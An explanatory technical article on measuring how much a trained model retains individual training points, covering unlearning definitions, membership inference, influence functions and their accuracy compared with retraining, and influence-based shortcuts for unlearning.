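# Gradient-based measures of how much a trained model retains a training point, and their use as unlearning scores

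## What does it mean for a model to retain a training point?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) traces the demand for it to privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. If the organisation trained a model on those data, it may have to update the model as well. It could retrain the model without the data, but this is often too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 100 million dollars for training the language model GPT-4. Researchers have therefore proposed many cheaper procedures that edit the existing model,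 but somebody then has to check whether the edit worked.

One family of measures uses gradients, which training computes anyway, to assign each training point a number that should reflect how much of the point the model retains. Whether the number does so depends on what "retains" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

### Training and retraining

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, millions of them in a small image classifier and billions in a large language model. A loss function measures how far the model's prediction for a training point, such as a labeled photograph or a passage of text, is from the right answer, so a low loss means a close fit. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The gradient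 of a single point's loss is called a per-example gradient, and its length is the gradient norm.

Training by gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient. Each step normally uses a small random batch of points instead of the whole dataset:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters after $t$ steps, $\ell_i$ is the loss of point $i$, $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the step size. A point affects the parameters through its gradient at the steps whose batches include it. Each of these steps also changes the parameters at which training computes all later gradients, so the point's effect soon mixes with the effects of other points, and no part of the final model is due to that point alone.

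A deletion request splits the training data $D$ into the forget set $F$, which contains the points to remove, and the retain set $R$, which contains the rest. A retrained model is trained from scratch on $R$ alone, using the same procedure as the original model. It serves as the reference for successful forgetting because it never trained on $F$.

### Why the comparison needs many models

The distance between the parameters of an unlearned model and those of a single retrained model is hard to interpret, because two runs on identical data also end with different parameters. This happens because the starting values and the order of the batches are random. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the starting values matter more for estimates of a point's influence. A large distance also need not mean a different function because, as Hayes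 and colleagues point out, reordering the units inside a neural network can move its parameters a long way without changing any prediction.

The usual remedy is to treat training as a draw from a distribution over models. The dataset and the recipe fix the distribution, and each run yields one sample. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of a training point $z$ accordingly:

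$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\left(m_\#\mu_D \,\|\, m_\#\mu_{D\setminus z}\right)$$

The symbol $\mu_D$ denotes the distribution of models trained on $D$, and $m$ is a measurement of a model, such as its loss on a test point. The distribution of that measurement over training runs is then $m_\#\mu_D$, and $\Delta$ is any chosen measure of how far two distributions differ. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary sharply from run to run. Comparing only the averages would have missed the second point, so the choice of $\Delta$ matters.

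Retained influence, then, is the difference between the distribution of models trained with a point and the distribution of models trained without it. After unlearning, the distribution of unlearned models takes the place of the former. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the comparison a precise form borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output may depend on one person's data. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training recipe and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning procedure. The procedure achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

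$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(R)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),F,D)\in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one distribution than under the other. With both at zero the distributions coincide, which is exact unlearning. *Position* (2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that aim at such a match, exact or approximate, since a model can stop producing some output and still be far from any retrained model.

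This definition has weaknesses. The retrained models used as the reference depend on the training recipe. A statistical test in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) could tell retrained models from others trained on the same retain set with a different batch size and half as many steps. None of these models had trained on the forget set, so the difference was not evidence of retention. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that the retain set may carry information correlated with the forget set, and for that reason does not call a retrained model a gold standard. Also, a model's owner usually has one model, not a distribution of them. *MAGIC* (2025) argues that existing methods predict how a new model would behave on average, and proposes holding the randomness fixed so that any change in one particular model comes from the data alone. It is also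 legitimate to ask how the data affects one particular model, but the answer is different for each random seed.

### Four things a score can confuse

A training point's retained influence is the effect that removing it from the training data would have on the model. A score may instead reflect how well the model fits the point, how much information about the point the parameters hold, or how easily someone could recover the point from the model. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

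Fit is a single model's loss at the point, so a close fit does not show that training on the point made any difference. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text containing the question of what $2^{100}$ equals and its answer. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the answer well whether or not it trained on that text.

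Morris and colleagues measure information by how many bits the trained model saves when it is used to compress the text. They subtract the bits that a reference model with general knowledge of the data would already save. The remainder, which they call "unintended memorization", is information about the specific text rather than the patterns behind it. They estimate that GPT-type language models have a total capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Because this capacity is finite, a model trained on a very large dataset cannot hold much specific information about the average point.

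Whether a training text can be recovered depends on the attacker as well as the model. The common test gives a language model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected the 50-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) that a model could complete word for word from their first halves. They deleted these sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without training on that sequence.

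The four meanings differ most clearly when the training data contain near-duplicates. Suppose one web page contains a woman's address, and a second page is identical except for a comma. She asks for only the first page to be deleted. Removing it from the training data has almost no effect on the trained model, because the second page contains the same information. Yet the original model fits the first page closely, its parameters hold the address, and a suitable prompt may make it output the address. By the standard of retraining, there is almost nothing to unlearn about that page, but the woman would probably disagree because the model still holds her address.

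Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates change the effect of removing a record. They fine-tuned 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on question-and-answer records, including each record in a given version's training set with probability one half. Of the 1,500 records, 1,000 were unique, and the rest came in groups of five, each with a true answer and four copies with one token replaced. For each record, they subtracted the average loss of the models trained with it from that of the models trained without it. The difference was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. When prompted with the question, the models produced answers whose average overlap with the true answer, from 0 to 1, was 0.070 for unique records and 0.363 for duplicated ones.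 The duplicated records were therefore about five times easier to recover, though removing one had roughly a third of the effect. The effect was smaller because a model trained without one of these records had still trained on two of its four near-duplicates on average.

A score that accurately measures retained influence will therefore rank the duplicated records as less retained. This ranking is correct for judging whether a deletion procedure worked, but misleading for judging whether an address can leak.

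### What a retrained model does with forgotten points

People often expect a model that has forgotten a point to get it wrong. For points chosen at random this is a mistake, and Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove as much in a few lines. Let the training points be independent draws from a population $P$, and choose by lot which of them to forget. Let $\hat\theta_R$ be the parameters of the retrained model and $\mathcal{L}_F$ the average loss on the forget set. Then

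$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_F(\hat\theta_R)\mid R\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\left[\ell(\hat\theta_R;Z)\right]$$

The left side is the expected loss on the forgotten points, and the right side is the expected loss on a fresh point from the population. The two are equal because, with the retain set fixed, the forgotten points are still independent draws from $P$, and the retrained model is independent of them since it depends only on the retain set. After random deletion and retraining, the forget set is therefore a test set for the retrained model. The same identity holds with accuracy in place of loss.

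The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this. They deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Averaged over three runs, the retrained model correctly labelled 94.75% of the forgotten images, 94.35% of the test images and 100% of the retained ones. An unlearning method should therefore bring accuracy on the forget set to about 95%. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set, lowered accuracy there to 20.02%, but it also lowered accuracy on the retained and test images to about 20%, which ruined the classifier. Further training on the retain set alone left accuracy on the forget set at 99.74%, about five points too high.

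The result holds only for averages under random deletion. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) compares random deletion with two other cases. If the forget set is an entire class of images, a retrained model should fail on it. A retrained model's behavior is unpredictable when the forget set consists of points that the original model got wrong. Actual deletion requests are hardly random either. A single unusual photograph may also be far from the population average, so the identity gives no target for that photograph alone.

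### Membership inference and the case for a cheaper score

Membership inference is the task of determining from a model whether a given point was in its training data. Models tend to fit their training points more closely than other points, so the simplest test computes the loss on the point and classifies it as a member if the loss falls below a threshold. A single threshold mistakes easy points for training points, because a clear photograph of a horse has a low loss in almost any good classifier. Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains by the same recipe on random subsets of similar data. Some of these models trained on the point and some did not, so the tester can estimate the loss to expect in either case and check which group the model in question resembles. Tests are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random member above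 a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5. For unlearning, the test has to separate forgotten points from points that were never used. If it does no better than guessing, that counts in favour of the unlearning procedure, provided the test was strong. Hayes and colleagues found that the tests then common in the field, which apply one rule to all points, made unlearning methods look considerably more private than tests tailored to each point did.

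Strong membership inference tests take a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models to study them, with 128 reference models for each attack. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. An attack's success at identifying training texts also had little to do with whether those texts could be extracted from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that one attack ranked most confidently as members, 713 were members, and the easiest of those to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

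Even a perfect deletion can leave no change that such a test can detect. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models in an experiment that left out one target point at a time, so they knew every deletion was genuine. Many deletions went undetected at the permitted rate of false alarms. In one comparison, deletion was detectable for 7.8% of the targets only from internal activations beyond those that feed the model's predictions. An evaluator who sees no change therefore can't tell whether the model still retains the point or has lost it without visible effect.

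A gradient-based score is therefore appealing, because anyone holding the model could compute it without retraining or reference models. The score must still be correct for a retrained model, the one case where the right answer is certain. Tu and colleagues call their version of this requirement zero grounding, meaning that a retrained model should give an attacker no advantage in separating forgotten points from test points, since it trained on neither. Plain attack accuracy can fail this requirement. If the forget set happens to contain easier images than the test set, a loss threshold will appear to detect membership even in the retrained model. Tu and colleagues remove this bias by averaging over all ways of splitting the data, so that each point serves equally often as a forgotten point and as a test point.

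A score should thus give a point the model never trained on the same value it gives comparable fresh points. Preferably this value is known beforehand, but it need not be zero. The argument for random deletion applies to any quantity with a finite average that is computed from a retrained model and a point, including the gradient norm. After a successful random deletion, the forgotten points should have the same average gradient norm as new data. An unlearning method that drives their norms to zero has overshot unless new data also have zero gradients.

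## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing a point, and how accurate are they?

An influence function is a formula that predicts how a trained model would change if one training point counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find observations that distort a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning to trace a prediction back to the training data. The formula needs the trained model, the training data and some derivatives, but no retraining. Its predictions are accurate for simple models with a single best setting of the parameters but often inaccurate for deep networks, and much of the later research has tried to explain why.

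### From a small change of weight to removal

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ points, $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Removing a point $z$ outright is a jump, and calculus deals with gradual changes. Koh and Liang therefore give $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and ask where the minimum moves:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left\{\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)\right\}$$

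With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the original model. Since $z$ already has weight $1/n$ in the average, $\varepsilon=-1/n$ cancels it and leaves only the other points. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

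$$\left[\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_D+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell_z\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_z=0$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ only $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_D$ remains in the brackets. This is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Solving for the derivative yields the influence function:

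$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

To estimate the effect of removal, multiply this rate of change by $-1/n$:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

The two minus signs cancel, so removing $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on $z$. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss. Along a sharply curved direction, even a small move raises the loss on the other points a lot, so the minimum hardly shifts. The same gradient produces a large shift along a flat direction.

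The change in the loss on some other point $t$ follows by the chain rule:

$$\ell_t(\hat\theta_{-z})-\ell_t(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell_t(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that $z$ helped the model with $t$. The inverse Hessian is essential. Koh and Liang left it out when they recomputed the scores for a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 then appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. Many of those 7s were harmful according to the full formula.

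Setting $t=z$ gives the self-influence, the estimated rise in a point's own loss when it leaves the training data:

$$\text{SI}(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

Self-influence cannot be negative if the loss curves upward in every direction. Koh and Liang used it to look for wrong labels. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 emails in a spam filter's training set and ranked all the emails by self-influence. Checking emails in that order found the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest training loss first. Later work has also used self-influence to test whether a point was in the training set.

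### Removing a whole forget set

First-order effects add up. If the forget set $F$ makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the training data, summing the individual estimates gives $\rho H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\hat\theta)$. The Hessian in this expression still includes the curvature of the forgotten points, although the retrained model never trains on them. Wu and colleagues derive a version without that flaw. They expand the gradient of the retain-set loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ around the original parameters, writing $H_R$ for the Hessian of that loss:

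$$0=\nabla\mathcal{L}_R(\hat\theta_R)\approx\nabla\mathcal{L}_R(\hat\theta)+H_R\,(\hat\theta_R-\hat\theta)$$

The left side is zero because the retrained model minimises the retain loss. The original model minimises the full loss, so $(1-\rho)\nabla\mathcal{L}_R(\hat\theta)=-\rho\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\hat\theta)$. Substituting gives

$$\hat\theta_R-\hat\theta\approx\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\hat\theta)$$

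with an error of the order of the squared displacement. The derivation requires that training has converged, that $H_R$ has an inverse and that the retrained model lies in the same valley of the loss as the original.

A simple example is a dataset of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 10. The model is a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$ on each number $x$, so training returns the mean, which is 1. Removing the 10 moves the mean to 0, a change of $-1$. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $1-10=-9$, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. The full-data formula therefore gives $\frac{1}{10}\times(-9)=-0.9$, and the retain-set formula gives $\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times(-9)=-1$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. Self-influence also underestimates the effect of removal, predicting that the loss on the 10 will rise by $81/10=8.1$ when it rises by 9.5, from 40.5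 to 50.

In this example the full-data formula misses a fraction $\rho$ of the true shift, so it captures only half the effect of deleting half the data. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) adapts a general result of this kind. For strictly convex losses with bounded and smoothly varying derivatives, the error in the predicted test loss is at most a constant times $\rho^2$, while the effect itself is usually of order $\rho$, so in theory the estimate is accurate for small forget sets. However, the constant can be large, and the formula can fail even for a single point if that point has high leverage, meaning that its own label largely determines the model's prediction at that point.

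Gradient ascent on the forget set has the right sign by this formula but leaves out the inverse Hessian, and Wu and colleagues stress that it is not the first-order path to the retrained model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping the inverse Hessian in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*. Deleting a point has the same estimated effect as adding an imaginary point with the opposite gradient. The inverse Hessian appears in both estimates, so it cancels when they are set equal. Liu, Wu and colleagues then train on the imaginary point with an ordinary gradient step. The cancellation is sound, but the gradient step is a new approximation, since fully training on the imaginary point would bring the inverse Hessian back. They acknowledge that this step alone may make the model forget too much, so their method adds a correction from the remaining data.

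### How to invert a matrix that is too large to store

A network with one million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The formulas need only the product of the inverse with one gradient $v$, however, and software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without ever forming the Hessian, at about the cost of computing a gradient. Koh and Liang used two iterative solvers that exploit this. The conjugate gradient method looks for the vector $u$ that minimises $\frac12u^\top Hu-v^\top u$, which is the vector satisfying $Hu=v$. Each iteration passes through the whole training set. A stochastic method called LiSSA draws only one training point $s_j$ per step:

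$$u_j=v+\left(I-\nabla^2\ell_{s_j}\right)u_{j-1},\qquad u_0=v$$

If $u$ converges on average, its limit satisfies $u=v+(I-H)u$, which again gives $Hu=v$. The loss must first be scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. For a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results.

To find which training points affect one test point, we can solve for $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_t$ once and multiply the result by each training gradient. Each additional test point needs another solve. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, notes that methods that retrain models may be faster when there are many test points. Self-influence requires even more solves, since every training point needs its own.

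A more basic problem in deep networks is that the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Most of its eigenvalues, which measure the loss's curvature along particular directions, are close to zero, and some are negative. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a smallest eigenvalue of about $-5$ in an image classifier whose regularisation added only about $10^{-4}$ to it. Practitioners usually replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix and $\lambda I$ is a damping term. $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the network itself. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that $G$ therefore has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual classification loss is. Damping then raises every eigenvalue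 by $\lambda$.

Damping makes the calculation possible, but it also changes the answer. In a direction with curvature $h$, it multiplies the gradient by $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/h$. This has little effect in sharply curved directions, but in flat ones, where the undamped formula predicts the largest moves, it limits the multiplier to at most $1/\lambda$. Damping is equivalent to retraining with a penalty on moving away from the original parameters. In the ten-number example, $\lambda=1$ would halve the estimated shift from $-0.9$ to $-0.45$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature, self-influence becomes the squared gradient norm divided by $n\lambda$, so the gradient norm is a form of self-influence that treats all directions as equally curved.

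In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the damped Gauss–Newton matrix with Kronecker-factored curvature. This approximation treats each layer separately and writes its block of the matrix as the Kronecker product of two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting the two small matrices inverts the whole block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. The approximation ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients.

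### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang compared the changes in test loss they predicted with the actual changes after removing training points. For logistic regression, the two agreed closely across the 500 most influential training points. For a convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. They also checked only the 100 points with the largest estimates, and they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

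Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran similar checks on larger networks. For a given test image, they removed each of the 40 training points with the largest estimates in turn and continued training for 6% of the original steps. They then measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 if the two orderings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in the small network, 0.51 in one with 44,000 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper classifier. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with median loss.

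Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had mixed effects. It raised the correlation in the small MNIST network from 0.35 to 0.87, which fits the theory, since the penalty adds upward curvature to the loss. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.69 without it.

In the small network, Basu and colleagues also tested training points around the 30th percentile of estimated influence, where the estimates matched retraining much less well than for the top points. This matters for unlearning because people may ask to delete any record, not just the most influential ones. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. However, the retraining reference was also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the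 test images fell by 0.679. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, therefore re-examined the metrics and procedures for such comparisons.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- Influence functions describe a move from the existing model, whereas retraining starts from fresh parameters and may reach a different minimum.
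- Damping holds the parameters near their old values.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so a model that trains further without the point changes partly because of the extra training.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The iterative solver returns only an approximate answer.

Across regression, image and language tasks, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. The straight-line and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function:

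$$\arg\min_\theta\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell_z(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\right\}$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they have converged, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for point $i$. The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, grows as that output moves away from the original model's output. For common losses, minimising it amounts to training on the original model's predictions as labels. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, and the last term is the damping penalty. The minimiser is a model that fits $z$ worse while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to the original.

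For several networks trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues deleted random training points one at a time, 20 in all, and computed the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measures of what the deletion did to test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the point | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
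| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 points, correlations of 0.2 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the first column is consistent with no relation. The points were random, whereas Basu and colleagues chose top-ranked ones, and this probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results.

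Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled points, and researchers have since adopted it widely. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), on the influence of groups of points, uses it as the reference instead of the response to the reweighted training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the original formula's poor practical performance. The substitution is a serious problem for unlearning, however, because the response takes the original model's predictions as its targets, including any effect the deleted point had on them. Retraining without the point doesn't use those predictions. An estimate can therefore agree almost perfectly with the proximal Bregman response and still be a poor measure of how far a model is from forgetting the point.

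Longer training makes the estimates worse. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the loss need not be convex. If the Hessian is invertible, a slightly changed loss has a stationary point near the old one, and the influence function gives its approximate position. But nothing guarantees that retraining will end up there. To see where it goes, they follow the derivative of the parameters, $\delta_t=d\theta_t/d\varepsilon$, through the training run. With step size $\eta$ and the Hessian $H_t$ at step $t$,

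$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)$$

Each step adds a new contribution from $z$, while the curvature changes the effect of all earlier contributions. If the gradient and Hessian stay constant and the curvature is positive in every direction, $\delta_t$ converges to $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, which is the influence function. In directions where the curvature is negative, the factor $I-\eta H_t$ exceeds 1 and the effect grows with every step. In experiments with BERT, a language model, and with ResNet, the gap between the original and changed runs grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. The influence estimates lost their predictive power as training went on, even with all randomness held fixed. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a limited amount of fine-tuning, but not of retraining in general.

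Random variation between training runs also makes influence estimates less reliable. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* found that the effect of one training point on a prediction was often smaller than this variation. Pairs of training and test points with an effect that stood out from the noise were rare, and the paper recommends trusting influence estimates only for such pairs. The noise also means that checking an estimate can take many training runs. If the standard deviation of the loss on a test point between runs is ten times the effect of a removal, it takes about 800 runs with the point and 800 without it for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

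### What newer estimators repair

Some methods improve the estimate of the inverse Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues use the Arnoldi method, which finds the directions of strongest curvature and restricts the calculation to them. This avoids dividing by eigenvalues close to zero but ignores movement along flat directions. Wu and colleagues point to a 2024 variant of LiSSA that uses information about the eigenvalues to guide the solver. These methods reduce solver error, which Bae and colleagues found to be a small part of the mismatch in most networks. They do not address the difference between continued training and retraining.

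Differentiating through training applies the recursion for $\delta_t$ to the steps that training actually took, so it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a model that has converged to a minimum. It estimates the effect of removing a point on a run that starts from the original starting values. MAGIC, the 2025 method that holds the randomness of training fixed, works this way. The approach requires details of the training run, which someone who has only the finished model may lack. It also still relies on a derivative, so it can fail when the run responds sharply to a small change in the point's weight.

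Bayesian influence functions replace the single trained model with a distribution over models, in which parameters with a lower training loss are more probable. If the probability of $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-n\mathcal{L}_D(\theta))$, then differentiating the expected loss on $t$ with respect to the weight of $z$ gives a simple estimate for removal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{-z}[\ell_t]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_t]\approx\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_t(\theta),\ell_z(\theta)\big)$$

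The method samples many models near the trained one and computes the covariance between their losses on the two points. Around a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, this covariance is approximately $\frac1n\nabla\ell_t^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, the classical formula, but it is also defined when the Hessian has no inverse. Most of the computation is now in the sampling. A sampler that starts at the trained model explores only its neighbourhood, so the estimate may not match the result of retraining if the retrained model reaches a different minimum.

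Comparing two influence estimates is sometimes more useful than either alone. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that an image classifier misclassified certain test images. Ordinary influence scores for one misclassified image, computed with Kronecker-factored curvature, identified only a few of the poisoned images and flagged many clean ones. They then recomputed the scores after blurring, rotating or recolouring the test image and giving it a random label. The scores of poisoned training images consistently fell, whereas those of clean images showed no clear trend. The original scores contained some information about the poison, but too little to identify it with a simple threshold.

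### Influence estimates as a tool for unlearning

If the estimated displacement were accurate, one could use it to delete data. Wu and colleagues tested this idea indirectly on the random CIFAR-10 deletions described earlier. They computed $H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_F$ with a damped Hessian and 20 conjugate gradient iterations. They then altered training images so that a short round of further training would move the parameters in roughly that direction, instead of adding the result to the parameters directly.

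The method did not work. Its best version still labelled 100% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with about 95% for the retrained model. A membership test separated forgotten images from test images with an AUC of 0.541, compared with 0.496 for the retrained model, which is about the same as guessing. Wu and colleagues also averaged the differences from the retrained model over several measures of accuracy and membership. This average was 4.37 for the best version and 1.75 for SalUn, an unlearning method that changes only the parameters most closely tied to the forget set. In three repetitions with different random seeds, altering the images changed the average by $+0.063$, $+0.033$ and $-0.011$ relative to leaving them unaltered, and the method failed the criteria set in advance each time.

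The experiment is weaker evidence about the influence formula than these numbers make it seem, because the solver remained far from an exact solution. Its relative error, which would be zero for an exact solution, was 0.985 after 20 iterations and still 0.980 after 80. The image changes computed from the 20-iteration and 80-iteration solutions also pointed in largely different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.219. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to the vector the solver produced and does not show that a fully solved one would fail. It may also be impossible to produce the desired parameter change by changing images.

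Kleiman and colleagues propose a more modest use. They argue that an unlearning procedure can skip points that had almost no influence, because there is nothing to remove. They first checked that such points exist by removing the lowest-ranked ones and retraining. Using self-influence scores from LESS, a method that compares compressed gradients, they could remove about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images before the retrained model became noticeably worse at labelling the removed images. They then tested the leading algorithms from a 2023 unlearning competition. Dropping low-influence points from both the forget set and the retain set beforehand cut running time by up to half. Dropping them from only the forget set, in a test where the model had to forget an entire class, cut the average time from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds. They could remove fewer points from CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images and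 each image therefore matters more.

Skipping the bottom 60% of points did not measurably worsen forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a membership test based on the loss was right 50.9% of the time after full unlearning and 50.7% after skipping, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of these membership tests apply one rule to all points, and Hayes and colleagues found tests of that kind too lenient. Kleiman and colleagues also used a stricter measure from the competition, which compares 20 unlearned models with 20 retrained ones separately for each forgotten point, and again found no clear difference. But the competition's algorithms reset or add noise to parts of the network and then train on the retain set, which can weaken the trace of any point, skipped or not. The results are therefore better evidence for skipping points with these algorithms than for the claim that the points had left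 no trace.

Near-duplicates are a more serious problem. Suppose one parameter $w$ depends only on two identical training points. Each has the loss $\frac12(w-1)^2$, and a penalty one tenth as strong pulls $w$ toward 0. Training on both points gives $w=2/2.1\approx0.95$. Removing one copy gives $1/1.1\approx0.91$, a small change, so each copy looks safe to skip. Removing both gives 0. If someone asks to delete both copies and the procedure skips each because of its individual score, the model keeps nearly everything it learned from them. Experiments with random deletion would seldom reveal this problem, because random forget sets rarely contain every copy of something. It would arise when a person asks to delete all records of an address.

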